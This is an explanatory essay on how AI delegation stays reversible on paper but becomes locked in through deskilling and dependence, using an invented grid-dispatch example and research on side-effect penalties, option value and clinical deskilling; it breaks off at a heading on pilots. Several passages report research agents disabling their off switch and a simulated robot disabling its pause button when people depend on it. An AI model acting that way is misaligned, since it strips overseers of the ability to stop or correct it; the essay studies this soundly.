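# Options that stay open on paper but close in practice through dependence and lock-in

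## When a choice can be undone on paper but not in practice

A decision is reversible when the people who made it can later undo it. Engineers, lawyers and officials build reversibility into large projects on purpose: they fit off switches, write termination clauses into contracts and keep the old procedures on file. These provisions often outlast the ability to use them. Skilled staff retire, equipment goes for scrap, other organisations adapt to the new arrangement, and after some years a choice that everyone still describes as open has closed. Economists and students of technology have long studied such cases under the name lock-in, meaning a state that persists because leaving it has become too costly or too hard to coordinate, even if a better one exists. (AI researchers also use the word in another sense: *The Lock-in Hypothesis* concerns beliefs that harden as language models learn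 opinions from people and feed them back.)

### An invented example: the regional grid

In a hypothetical case, an AI system takes over dispatch for a regional electricity grid. Dispatch means deciding which power plants run, and how hard, so that supply matches demand from moment to moment. Human dispatchers previously did this from a control room. The regional government keeps an off switch, a contract clause that lets it leave at six months' notice, and the old operating manuals. If asked in the first year whether the region could go back, an official would correctly say yes, because the dispatchers still work in the building.

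Ten years later, nobody can run the grid by hand, even though the switch works, the clause is in force and the manuals are on the shelf. Nobody decided to give up that ability at any point in those years. The dispatchers have retired or found other jobs. The manuals describe plants that have since closed, and they leave out the thousands of batteries that the AI system now schedules. When the supplier rebuilt the control room in year six, it left out the consoles people had once used to send instructions to the plants, since no one was using them anymore. Neighbouring grids trade power with the region every few minutes on schedules that the system produces. If someone pressed the switch, the software would stop within a second and much of the region would lose power.

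*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) raises the possibility that designers of AI-run industrial control systems may not build in human interfaces, much as driverless cars may have no steering wheel. This could hamper recovery after an attack. The paper treats this as a separate problem from fading skill, since operators who relearned how to run a system manually would still need an interface to do it.

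### Formal and practical reversibility

A plan is formally reversible if some permitted and physically possible sequence of actions would undo it. It is reversible in practice if the people concerned could carry out that sequence in time and without sacrificing more than they would accept. The region's plan remained formally reversible for all ten years, but at some point during that period, which nobody could date, it stopped being reversible in practice.

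"Permitted and physically possible" is a weak test of whether a choice can be undone. Even in year ten, the region could train a new crew, install consoles, write new manuals, reach terms with the neighbours, and take back the plants one at a time. Suppose this takes four years. That may be soon enough if the region wants to leave because the supplier has raised its prices, but it is too late if the system has begun to make dangerous errors. Practical reversibility therefore depends on the deadline and the budget, and the same choice can be reversible for one purpose and irreversible for another.

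If the region turns off an AI system, it needs a fallback, meaning people, equipment and procedures that can do the system's work until a replacement is running. Neither an off switch nor an exit clause provides one. The easiest way to use an exit clause is to switch to a different company's AI system, which ends the contract but leaves the region as dependent as before.

### Six conditions for a real reversal

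For the region to go back, and not merely be allowed to, six things have to be in place at the same time.

1. People who know how. Somebody must be able to dispatch a grid unaided, at the speed the work demands, without two years of training first.
2. An institution that remembers how. Good dispatchers achieve little without shift rosters, a chain of command and settled habits about who phones whom when a plant trips, and much of this never got into the manuals.
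3. A working alternative: consoles, telephone lines, and plants that can still take an instruction from a person.
4. A cost that people can afford in the time available. This includes the blackouts and clumsy decisions while a new crew finds its feet, as well as the invoices.
5. Cooperation from others who must move too. The neighbouring grids would have to accept slower, hand-made schedules, and they have their own reasons to refuse.
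6. Someone with both the authority and the wish to decide. A minister may have the power and see no reason to spend it on dismantling something that works, while an engineer who is desperate to go back has no power to order it.

One missing condition is enough to block the reversal. Money can partly make up for a gap, since a rich region with years to spare can pay to rebuild lost skill. But losing one condition also makes the others harder to keep. Once the dispatchers have gone, maintaining their consoles looks wasteful, and without the consoles there is nowhere to train new dispatchers.

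The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* contains a largely overlapping list for regulators. It divides the capability to intervene in a risky technology into technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A regulator who wants to restrict something new can manage with those four, but a region that wants to return to an older way of working also needs the older way to still exist.

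Reversibility has become a common way to judge plans because it looks easier to assess than outcomes. Suppose an AI system proposes a thirty-year redesign of the grid, and people must approve it without being able to follow all of the reasoning. They may be unable to tell whether the end state will be good, but they can still approve the plan in the hope of keeping the power to correct it. Researchers have turned this hope into formulas and procedures. A reversibility check is any test that a plan must pass to show that it can later be undone. A check that covered only the switch, the clause and the manuals would pass the grid in both year one and year ten.

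### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry predates today's AI systems. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what he called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it, but they do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

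The philosopher Marvin Croy's 1996 paper *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* sets out Collingridge's argument premise by premise. People can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences early or by reacting to them as they unfold. Both approaches fail, because early predictions are unreliable and the technology has become rigid by the time people react. The paper recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. The harms are now well known, but changing the car means changing a great deal else.

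Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the way technologies grow to depend on one another, so that changing one requires changing many. Genus and Stirling connect the idea to the economist Brian Arthur's work on technological lock-in. Collingridge found the problem at its worst in projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

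Collingridge also described how this rigidity reinforces itself, using an example from electricity planning. Planners fear a shortage more than a surplus, so they forecast demand generously and build large central plants to meet the forecast. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast seems to have been right. He called this the hedging circle. In each round, wrongly building another large plant looks like a less damaging mistake than wrongly relying on small local generation or energy saving. An AI dispatcher that performs well could take on more work in the same way. The region would connect more batteries because the system can handle them, and would then need the system because no human crew could handle so many.

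Collingridge thought prediction hopeless, so he worked on the other half of the problem. He argued that people deciding in ignorance should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible if a mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply, and if the harm it does is small and soon removed. In practice this meant low fixed costs, many small units instead of a few large ones, and several technical options kept open at once. Reversibility checks rest on much the same reasoning.

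Croy agrees that ease of correction matters, but argues that Collingridge's case for it relies on the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. Making decisions easier to correct costs money, and deciding how much to spend requires an estimate of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring cars for air pollution, because neither the foresight nor the instruments existed. The advice to keep options open also requires prediction. Every decision closes some options and opens others, and people cannot tell which ones they want to keep without some idea of the future. When a problem is pressing, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, the less flexible route may be the reasonable one.

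Croy offers a more modest alternative. Knowledge comes in degrees. People in 1990, for example, could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the car. So developers should pursue several options and make sure that some, though not necessarily all, are easy to correct.

This disagreement affects how to check a plan. Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. That is roughly true of formal reversibility, since an inspector can test the switch and read the contract. But most of the six conditions depend on people and organisations outside the system, so checking them means forecasting whether the region will still employ dispatchers in ten years, for example, or whether its neighbours will put up with slower schedules. Croy's argument is stronger here. Checking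 practical reversibility requires some of the prediction that people had hoped it would avoid, although how a control room will change over ten years is probably easier to forecast than whether a thirty-year redesign will turn out well.

### Formal and effective freedom

Political philosophers describe a similar gap between formal and effective freedom. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen built his capability approach on this distinction. The approach is to judge how people fare by what they are actually able to do and be, and not only by the rights and goods they hold. The entry on *The Capability Approach* (2011) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has the formal freedom to vote, since she has the right and nobody would stop her, but who cannot vote because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no transport.

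In his lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) quotes the economist Frank Knight, who held that "the practical question is one of power rather than of formal freedom". He adds the case of two people with identical bicycles, which give them very different abilities to get about because one of them is disabled. Writers in this tradition use the term conversion factors for the personal, social and environmental conditions that determine whether someone can turn a possession into an ability. The same applies to off switches. Two regions could own the same switch, contract and manuals, but only the one that still ran a shift by hand every month could use them.

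The lecture also helps to explain why such a loss can go unnoticed. Sen points out that standard consumer theory values a set of options by the one the consumer picks, so removing all the others counts as no loss. A region that is content with its AI system is in this position. It does not use manual dispatch, so losing it does not show up in bills or prompt complaints until the region wants something else. Sen was asking whether choice has value in itself. Even if it doesn't, an option that nobody wants today can be worth keeping because people may learn something that changes what they want.

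### Two statements from 2026

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) is a failure-mode analysis, which traces how a harmful process could unfold and which barriers would have to fail along the way. One chapter addresses the common reply that people can always switch a computer off. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that this is often true, but the reply assumes that people can identify the danger in time, that it sits in components they can reach, and that stopping it creates no greater hazard. Dependence undermines the last assumption. An organisation that has legal authority over a system and physical access to it may still face strong pressure to keep it running because it has no workable alternative. They write that the important question is whether delegation remains reversible in practice, which a nominal right to withdraw it does not settle.

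Their account of what intervention requires is close to the six conditions. People need to observe what the system is doing, locate the process responsible, hold effective authority and be able to isolate the relevant parts. It also matters how far important functions depend on the system and whether independent fallback capacity is available. Observing and locating come before all six conditions, since a region that has not noticed a fault will not try to intervene. The fallback's independence matters because a second copy of the same AI system would cover a fire in the server room but not a flaw in the software.

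Sienicki and Sienicki write all this as a mathematical function but give it no specific form or numbers, so it serves as a checklist but can't be used to measure anything. They caution that dependence can contribute to a gradual loss of human influence over events, but that neither dependence nor a failure to recover by a particular date proves the loss is permanent. Fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions can make stopping easier.

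The other statement comes from *AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that AI safety research has concentrated on aligning systems with human intentions and regulating their social effects, and has neglected the danger of dependence itself. They define AI lock-in as excessive reliance that leads to deskilling (losing the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken it over), makes people less able to function independently, and leaves whole systems vulnerable when the AI becomes unavailable or compromised. They see it already emerging among individuals, societies and nations, and they want preparations at each level before the dependence becomes irreversible. Much of their case rests on detailed scenarios of how a failure might spread from one person's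 fading skills to national infrastructure, which don't show how likely that is.

Their definition is broader than the economists' idea of a state that is too costly to leave, and it shifts attention from deciding to withdraw a system to losing it without choosing to. Kim and colleagues name service disruptions and geopolitical conflict as events that could make the harm much worse. If a trade dispute cut off the grid's supplier, the effect would be the same as using the off switch. The region would need the same dispatchers, consoles and cooperative neighbours as for a planned return, but would not get the six months' notice.

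## How reversibility is checked and what the checks leave out

The best-known formulas for checking reversibility come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Designers choose what earns reward, and they sometimes leave out things that matter. If they reward an agent for crossing a room quickly and set no penalty for breaking the vase in the middle, it will walk through the vase. In the late 2010s several researchers looked for a general penalty on changes that are hard to undo, so that designers would not have to anticipate every kind of damage.

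### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measured damage by how much harder it becomes to get to other states of the world. A state is a full description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, as far as the model covers them. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The reachability of state y from state x is

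R(x; y) = the largest value of E[γᴺ] over all policies the agent could follow

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes slow routes count for less. With γ at 0.99, a state 48 steps away has a reachability of about 0.62, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γ at 1, reachability is the probability that the agent ever gets from x to y, however long it takes.

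The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how things would stand without the agent's interference:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. The formula averages the loss in reachability relative to the baseline over every state x, counting any gain as zero. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times d, where the designers choose β. With a moderate β, the agent walks around the vase, which takes little extra time, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

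Older methods checked only whether the agent could return to one particular state. Any irreversible act then received the maximum penalty, so an agent that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the next ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues compared this kind of penalty with relative reachability in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box aside, where it can still be moved back. The agent took the shortest path under the older penalty and the longer one under relative reachability.

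The regional grid could pass this check in year ten. R is defined over the agent's policies, so it measures what the AI dispatcher could bring about while it is running. The dispatcher could restore any pattern of plant output the region had in year one, probably faster than the old crew could, so those states all remain reachable. R does not measure whether people could restore them with the system off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes this criticism of relative reachability and its successor, since both measure what an action forecloses "from the agent's perspective".

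Even "people dispatch the grid by hand" might count as a reachable state if the system could reach it by training a new crew for four years. With monthly steps and γ at 0.99, that return would score 0.62, and with γ at 1 it would count as no loss. The score would be the same whether the return cost five million or five billion, because R accounts for the time a return takes but not for any other resources it uses. Krakovna and colleagues list this among the problems they left open.

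A penalty also can't count the loss of skill unless the state includes it. If the model describes only plants, batteries, power lines and the off switch, a region is in the same state whether or not it has a practised crew. Designers could add the crew to the model, but they would need to measure how fast skills fade with disuse and decide how much the crew matters, since the formula gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning better weights from human feedback.

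### Baselines and inaction rollouts

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline s′. If it is the agent's starting state, which is an obvious choice, the agent has a reason to prevent any irreversible change, whoever causes it. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy simulation of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent with this baseline took it off the belt. A grid dispatcher with the same baseline would have a reason to interfere when the region closed an old power plant.

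Another candidate is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This stops the interference, but it led to a behaviour that Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. They rewarded an agent for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid both problems. At each step, it compares the result of the agent's action with the result of doing nothing for that one step. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version that performed well in all three of their main test worlds when combined with relative reachability.

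The comparison can also miss slow decline. Suppose the region's training school for dispatchers closes in year three for lack of recruits. From then on, the number of people who can run the grid falls every month, and it would fall just as fast in a month when the system did nothing. The decline therefore cancels out of the comparison. Over the next seven years, the region loses its last dispatchers and the system incurs no penalty. The system also has no incentive to reverse a decline it started earlier.

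Krakovna and colleagues knew of the problem in a simpler form. When an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage has become part of the baseline. Their repair is the inaction rollout, a simulation of the future in which the agent does nothing more. They run one rollout from the current state and one from the baseline, and compare the two futures. In place of V(s), the reachability of some target state from s, the penalty then uses

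RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

where sₖ is the state after k further steps of inaction, starting from s₀ = s, and the factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one. The vase breaks in one future and survives in the other, so the agent pays at the moment it puts the vase on the belt.

This is an improvement for the grid, provided the model includes the operators' skills. When the system takes over a block of plants from a human shift, a long enough rollout would show the shift disbanding and its members forgetting how to do the work. The penalty would then apply to the takeover itself, when the region could still refuse it.

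However, rollouts have to reach far enough ahead to capture delayed effects. Turner and colleagues compared futures nine steps long. The formula above has no cut-off, but it gives later effects less weight. With daily steps and γ at 0.99, an effect three years away has less than one fifty-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one.

A rollout also switches the agent off only to work out which states come next. V still measures what the agent could achieve from those states if it started acting again, so a blacked-out region that only the AI system could restart would count as recoverable.

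The most awkward limit is the definition of "doing nothing." Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Because the car crashes in the comparison case, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. By year ten, inaction by the dispatcher would likewise cause a blackout. As the region depends more on the system, the comparison case gets worse and further damage adds less to the penalty.

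*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) raises a related objection. If the rollout assumes that the agent stops after its current action, an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing. A planned handover of the grid to a human crew would also look reckless, because the simulation would cut it off after the first step. The paper recommends other rollout policies, such as the one the agent is following. The simulation would then include the benefits of a phased handover. But a dispatcher that planned to keep running would also keep running in the simulation, so the state of the fallback would not affect the simulated outcome.

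### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues, who proposed the stepwise baseline, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. Designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, and penalise the agent for changing how well it could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did its best for that goal. The agent's adjusted reward is

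R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the ordinary reward, λ sets how cautious the agent should be, and Scale(s) is the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

The auxiliary goals need not resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their toy worlds. They attribute this to overlap between goals. For example, a wrecked machine gets in the way of nearly everything anyone might want to do in a factory.

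The vertical bars in the formula mean that the agent is penalised for gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from escaping being switched off, because the escape preserves abilities it would otherwise have lost. Krakovna and colleagues found the same thing when they tested both measures against the baseline in which the agent never acts. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents given the discounted versions that penalised any change left it alone.

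Delayed effects caused trouble here too. The version of the method without rollouts failed a test in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. The agent's only auxiliary goal is to stay on, and with the discount factor that Turner and colleagues used, 0.996, staying on indefinitely is worth 250. But disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of only 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it at the second.

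The method protects one kind of reversal well, in which designers correct a wrongly specified reward and the same agent goes on to pursue the right one. The region needs this if it decides that its AI dispatcher should favour clean power over cheap power. It needs something else if it wants to withdraw fully and go back to doing the work without AI. The penalty depends on the system's own ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, which doesn't change when the last human dispatcher retires, so the penalty doesn't change either.

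Penalizing gains helps a little, since bringing thousands of new batteries under the system's control would raise the Qᵢ and incur a penalty. But if the region's own engineers connect the batteries, the gain appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The penalty for a given change also shrinks as the system's reach grows. A change of 5 is 5% of a scale of 100, but only 0.5% of a scale of 1,000.

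Later work made the penalty depend less on the agent's own abilities. In *Be Considerate* (2021), the agent finishes its task and other agents then act in the world it leaves behind. The penalty is based on a range of goals those other agents might have, which stand in for their welfare and continued agency. This is closer to the region's problem, because it concerns what others can do after the agent has stopped. But the other agents follow fixed policies learned beforehand, so they can't forget how to do anything.

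*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises the method further by allowing any scoring function in place of the Qᵢ. It also adjusts λ during use with a statistical technique that guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone could write a scoring function for the condition of the human fallback, but the guarantee would still cover only outcomes that people had defined as undesirable and could observe. It would not cover the loss of an unused skill, because nobody observes that loss.

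### Undoing single actions

Language-model agents now send messages, edit databases and place orders, and several papers from 2026 check whether each such action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that change nothing (such as reading a file), actions with an exact inverse (such as renaming it), actions that allow only burdensome compensation, and actions that allow no remedy. It argues that only changes to the tools or the workflow, not a better model or prompt, can reduce the burden of undoing an action. *POLAR* (2026) gives each proposed action a graded reversibility score and works out the steps that would reverse it, so that a person can inspect them before approving the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also sorts agent actions into reversibility classes and cites relative reachability as earlier work.

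These checks are more practical than the penalties, and an agent that deletes files needs them. But they would flag few problems on the grid, because most of a dispatcher's instructions, such as raising a plant's output or charging a battery, can be reversed by another instruction. Almost every action in a ten-year log could pass, because the dependence grew out of what people did in response. They retired, closed the school and left the consoles out of the new control room.

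### Quasi-option value

Economists approached reversibility by putting a value on keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness. Development is permanent, but people can revisit a decision to preserve the land once they know more. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

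Let D be the later benefit of developing the land and P the later benefit of preserving it, both uncertain today. If people preserve the land for now, the quasi-option value is

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The left-hand term is the expected benefit if people learn the values of D and P before choosing. The right-hand term is the expected benefit if they must choose without learning them. Suppose D is certainly 6, while P is equally likely to be 10 or 0. Without learning, people develop the land and get 6. With learning, they preserve it when P is 10 and develop it otherwise, for an average of 8, so the option to wait is worth 2.

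Fisher and Hanemann (1985) returned to the concept in *Quasi-Option Value* to clear up misconceptions about it. *Information and the concept of option value* showed that when the choice is between full development and none, quasi-option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. *What's the Option?* separates it from the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed for business investment. Quasi-option value is the benefit of learning, given that people preserve rather than develop, while the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving when people can learn. A region deciding whether to pay for a fallback needs a net figure, because the fallback has running costs.

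The term max(D, P) assumes that people can take the better course once they learn which one it is, so the formula can approve a plan that closes off options. The assumption is reasonable for wilderness, since undeveloped land is mostly still there the following year, but it fails for a dispatch crew, which doesn't stay intact if nobody uses it.

### What a way back is worth

The option's estimated value should be multiplied by q, the probability that reversal would succeed. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the AI dispatcher proves harmful, and that going back would then avoid a loss of 50. The option is worth 0.2 × 50 × q, or 10q, before subtracting the 5 it costs to maintain the fallback. All amounts are in the same units of money over the same period.

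| Chance that reversal succeeds (q) | Value of the option | Value minus upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −3 |

An analyst who looks only at formal reversibility sets q at 1 and reports a surplus of 5 in both year one and year ten. If q has fallen to 0.2, the region is paying 5 for a fallback worth 2, and would do better to abandon it or spend more on it. If spending another 3 on regular drills would bring q back up to 0.9, the region would pay 8 for a fallback worth 9.

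The fallback breaks even at q = 0.5, but this threshold depends on the other numbers. If the chance of harm were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the fallback would have to work every time to break even. The region must also discover the harm in time, which is what the OECD's definition means by an opportunity to learn. If monitoring caught only 60% of harmful cases early enough, a fallback with q = 0.9 would be worth 5.4, barely more than its upkeep.

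### Six conditions at once

A real reversal needs all six conditions, from skilled people to someone able and willing to decide. Suppose an auditor examines each condition separately and gives each a 0.9 chance of holding. If the six are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 0.53. The option is then worth 5.3, just above its upkeep, even though each condition scored well.

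The conditions are not independent, since losing one makes the others harder to keep. When conditions tend to hold or fail together, the chance that all six hold is higher than 0.53, and it reaches 0.9 if they always fail on the same occasions. If the failures never coincided, each would block the reversal in a different tenth of cases, and the chance of success would fall to 0.4. With the same six marks, the option could therefore be worth anything from 4 to 9, a range that includes break-even.

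How to interpret the marks depends on how the auditor arrived at them. If she tested the consoles with a trained crew at the desks, her 0.9 for equipment assumes that the crew exists. If every mark likewise assumes that the earlier conditions hold, the product of 0.53 is correct even if the conditions are not independent. If she tested on a quiet day, all the marks may be too high, because the region will want to go back when something has gone wrong. The same fault may have hit neighbouring grids that use the same system, and the region and its neighbours would then be trying to hire the same few retired dispatchers.

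### Measuring what people can achieve

A more direct repair is to measure people's abilities instead of the agent's. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system, which they call the robot, whose only objective is to increase human power over the long term and share it fairly. They define a person's power, in bits, as

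log₂ Σ C(g)²

where g runs over the goals the person might have and C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g, given how people and the robot are likely to behave. Someone who can secure any one of eight outcomes for certain has 3 bits of power. Squaring the probabilities favours reliable choices: two certain options are worth 1 bit, while four options that each succeed half the time are worth 0.

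In a small simulated world, a robot was trained only to increase the power of a person behind a locked door. This objective does not require information about what anyone wants. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

This removes the objection that the check covers only the agent's own options. The check can still miss dependence, because C(g) includes the robot's help. Suppose the region can secure eight outcomes with the AI dispatcher running and only two without it. As long as the system is expected to keep running, the metric is 3 bits, the same as for a region that could secure all eight by hand.

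In their 2026 revision, Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that can enable or disable its own pause button. The robot's objective is meant to protect human power, and it usually leaves the button enabled because being able to pause it is a form of power. But pausing also takes away the robot's help, and if people rely on that help heavily enough, the robot disables the button. In their simulation, human power is 100 with the robot and 90 without it, and the robot keeps the button enabled only if it expects people to press it less than about one time in eleven. Replacing 90 with 50 in their formulas lowers that threshold to about one in a hundred. Dependence could thus lead a robot with this objective to remove even people's formal option to pause it.

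Both papers suggest that designers make the robot plan as if it had some chance of breaking down at every step, which should discourage it from letting people depend on it too much. The strength of this effect depends on the chance they choose. In a simplified one-step version of the grid example, a 10% chance of breakdown lowers the dependent region's power from 3 bits to about 2.8. The full metric would change more, because it accounts for future steps and gives extra weight to periods when people have little power.

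The approach requires designers to supply a set of possible goals and a model of how people would act on each one, including their habits, mistakes, social norms and expectations of one another. The model could represent fading skill through the number that describes how reliably a person picks good actions, which the 2025 version allows to vary with circumstances. Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour. If a model overrated the retired dispatchers' skill, the check would miss the problem it was meant to detect.

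The metric also assesses people one at a time, calculating what each person could attain while averaging over everything that everyone else might want. Going back to manual dispatch requires dispatchers, a minister and the operators of several neighbouring grids to want the same thing at once, which is unlikely if their goals vary at random. Each person's power to bring it about would be close to zero even in year one, so losing that power by year ten would barely change the score. Heitzig and Potham mention in a footnote that one could define the power of groups through shared goals, which would suit this case better.

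Other researchers are developing related ideas. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) connects measures like this one with an older tradition that defines power by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is about how helping one person can harm another. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to language-model assistants and includes a study with human users. Its methods are for people working alongside an assistant, but the region needs to know what its people could do after losing one. Heitzig and Potham's hedge requires an estimate of this, and the most direct way to get it is to watch people do the work with the system off.

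## Loss of individual skill

Researchers have tested people without their usual technology in hospitals, classrooms and flight simulators. The results conflict, partly because some studies tested whether experts lose a skill they already have, while others tested whether beginners who learn with AI acquire the skill at all. On the regional grid, the first problem would affect the dispatchers who worked in the control room in year one, and the second would affect anyone hired later. Either problem would leave the region short of people who can run a shift, but dispatchers who are out of practice need to practice again, while recruits who never learned need someone to teach them.

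### Colonoscopy with the AI off

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI tools raise this rate in many trials by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

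Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool at the end of 2021. The centres then turned the tool on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without the tool fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

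The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by one closer to the average. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

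Another reason for doubt is that the detection rate with AI in the second period was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although this difference could be due to chance. Deskilling could explain the drop only if the doctors' loss of skill outweighed the tool's benefit. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the second-period rates both with and without AI.

Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without the tool. Doctors may well regain their focus sooner than they would relearn a lost skill, but the study did not follow them long enough to test this.

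A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing this. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

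| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian trial found no significant loss or gain of skill in either group. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement between the first and last phases disappeared once the analysis accounted for who performed each examination, because three doctors with low detection rates did few of the examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone.

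That is possible, but the trial can't confirm it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The group was also small, and its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

In Japan, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, tracked detection for three years at a centre that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who had high detection rates at the start kept improving, and those with low rates stayed about the same. As Pedersen and colleagues note, people get better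 at a job over three years, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. The doctors also had regular unaided practice throughout, which a dispatcher on a fully automated grid would not get.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance does not show how large or lasting the effects are. The Norwegian and Japanese results support that caution. Together, the three studies suggest that people who rely on AI could become worse at working without it, but that this is far from inevitable, at least where people keep practising.

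### What airline pilots keep and lose

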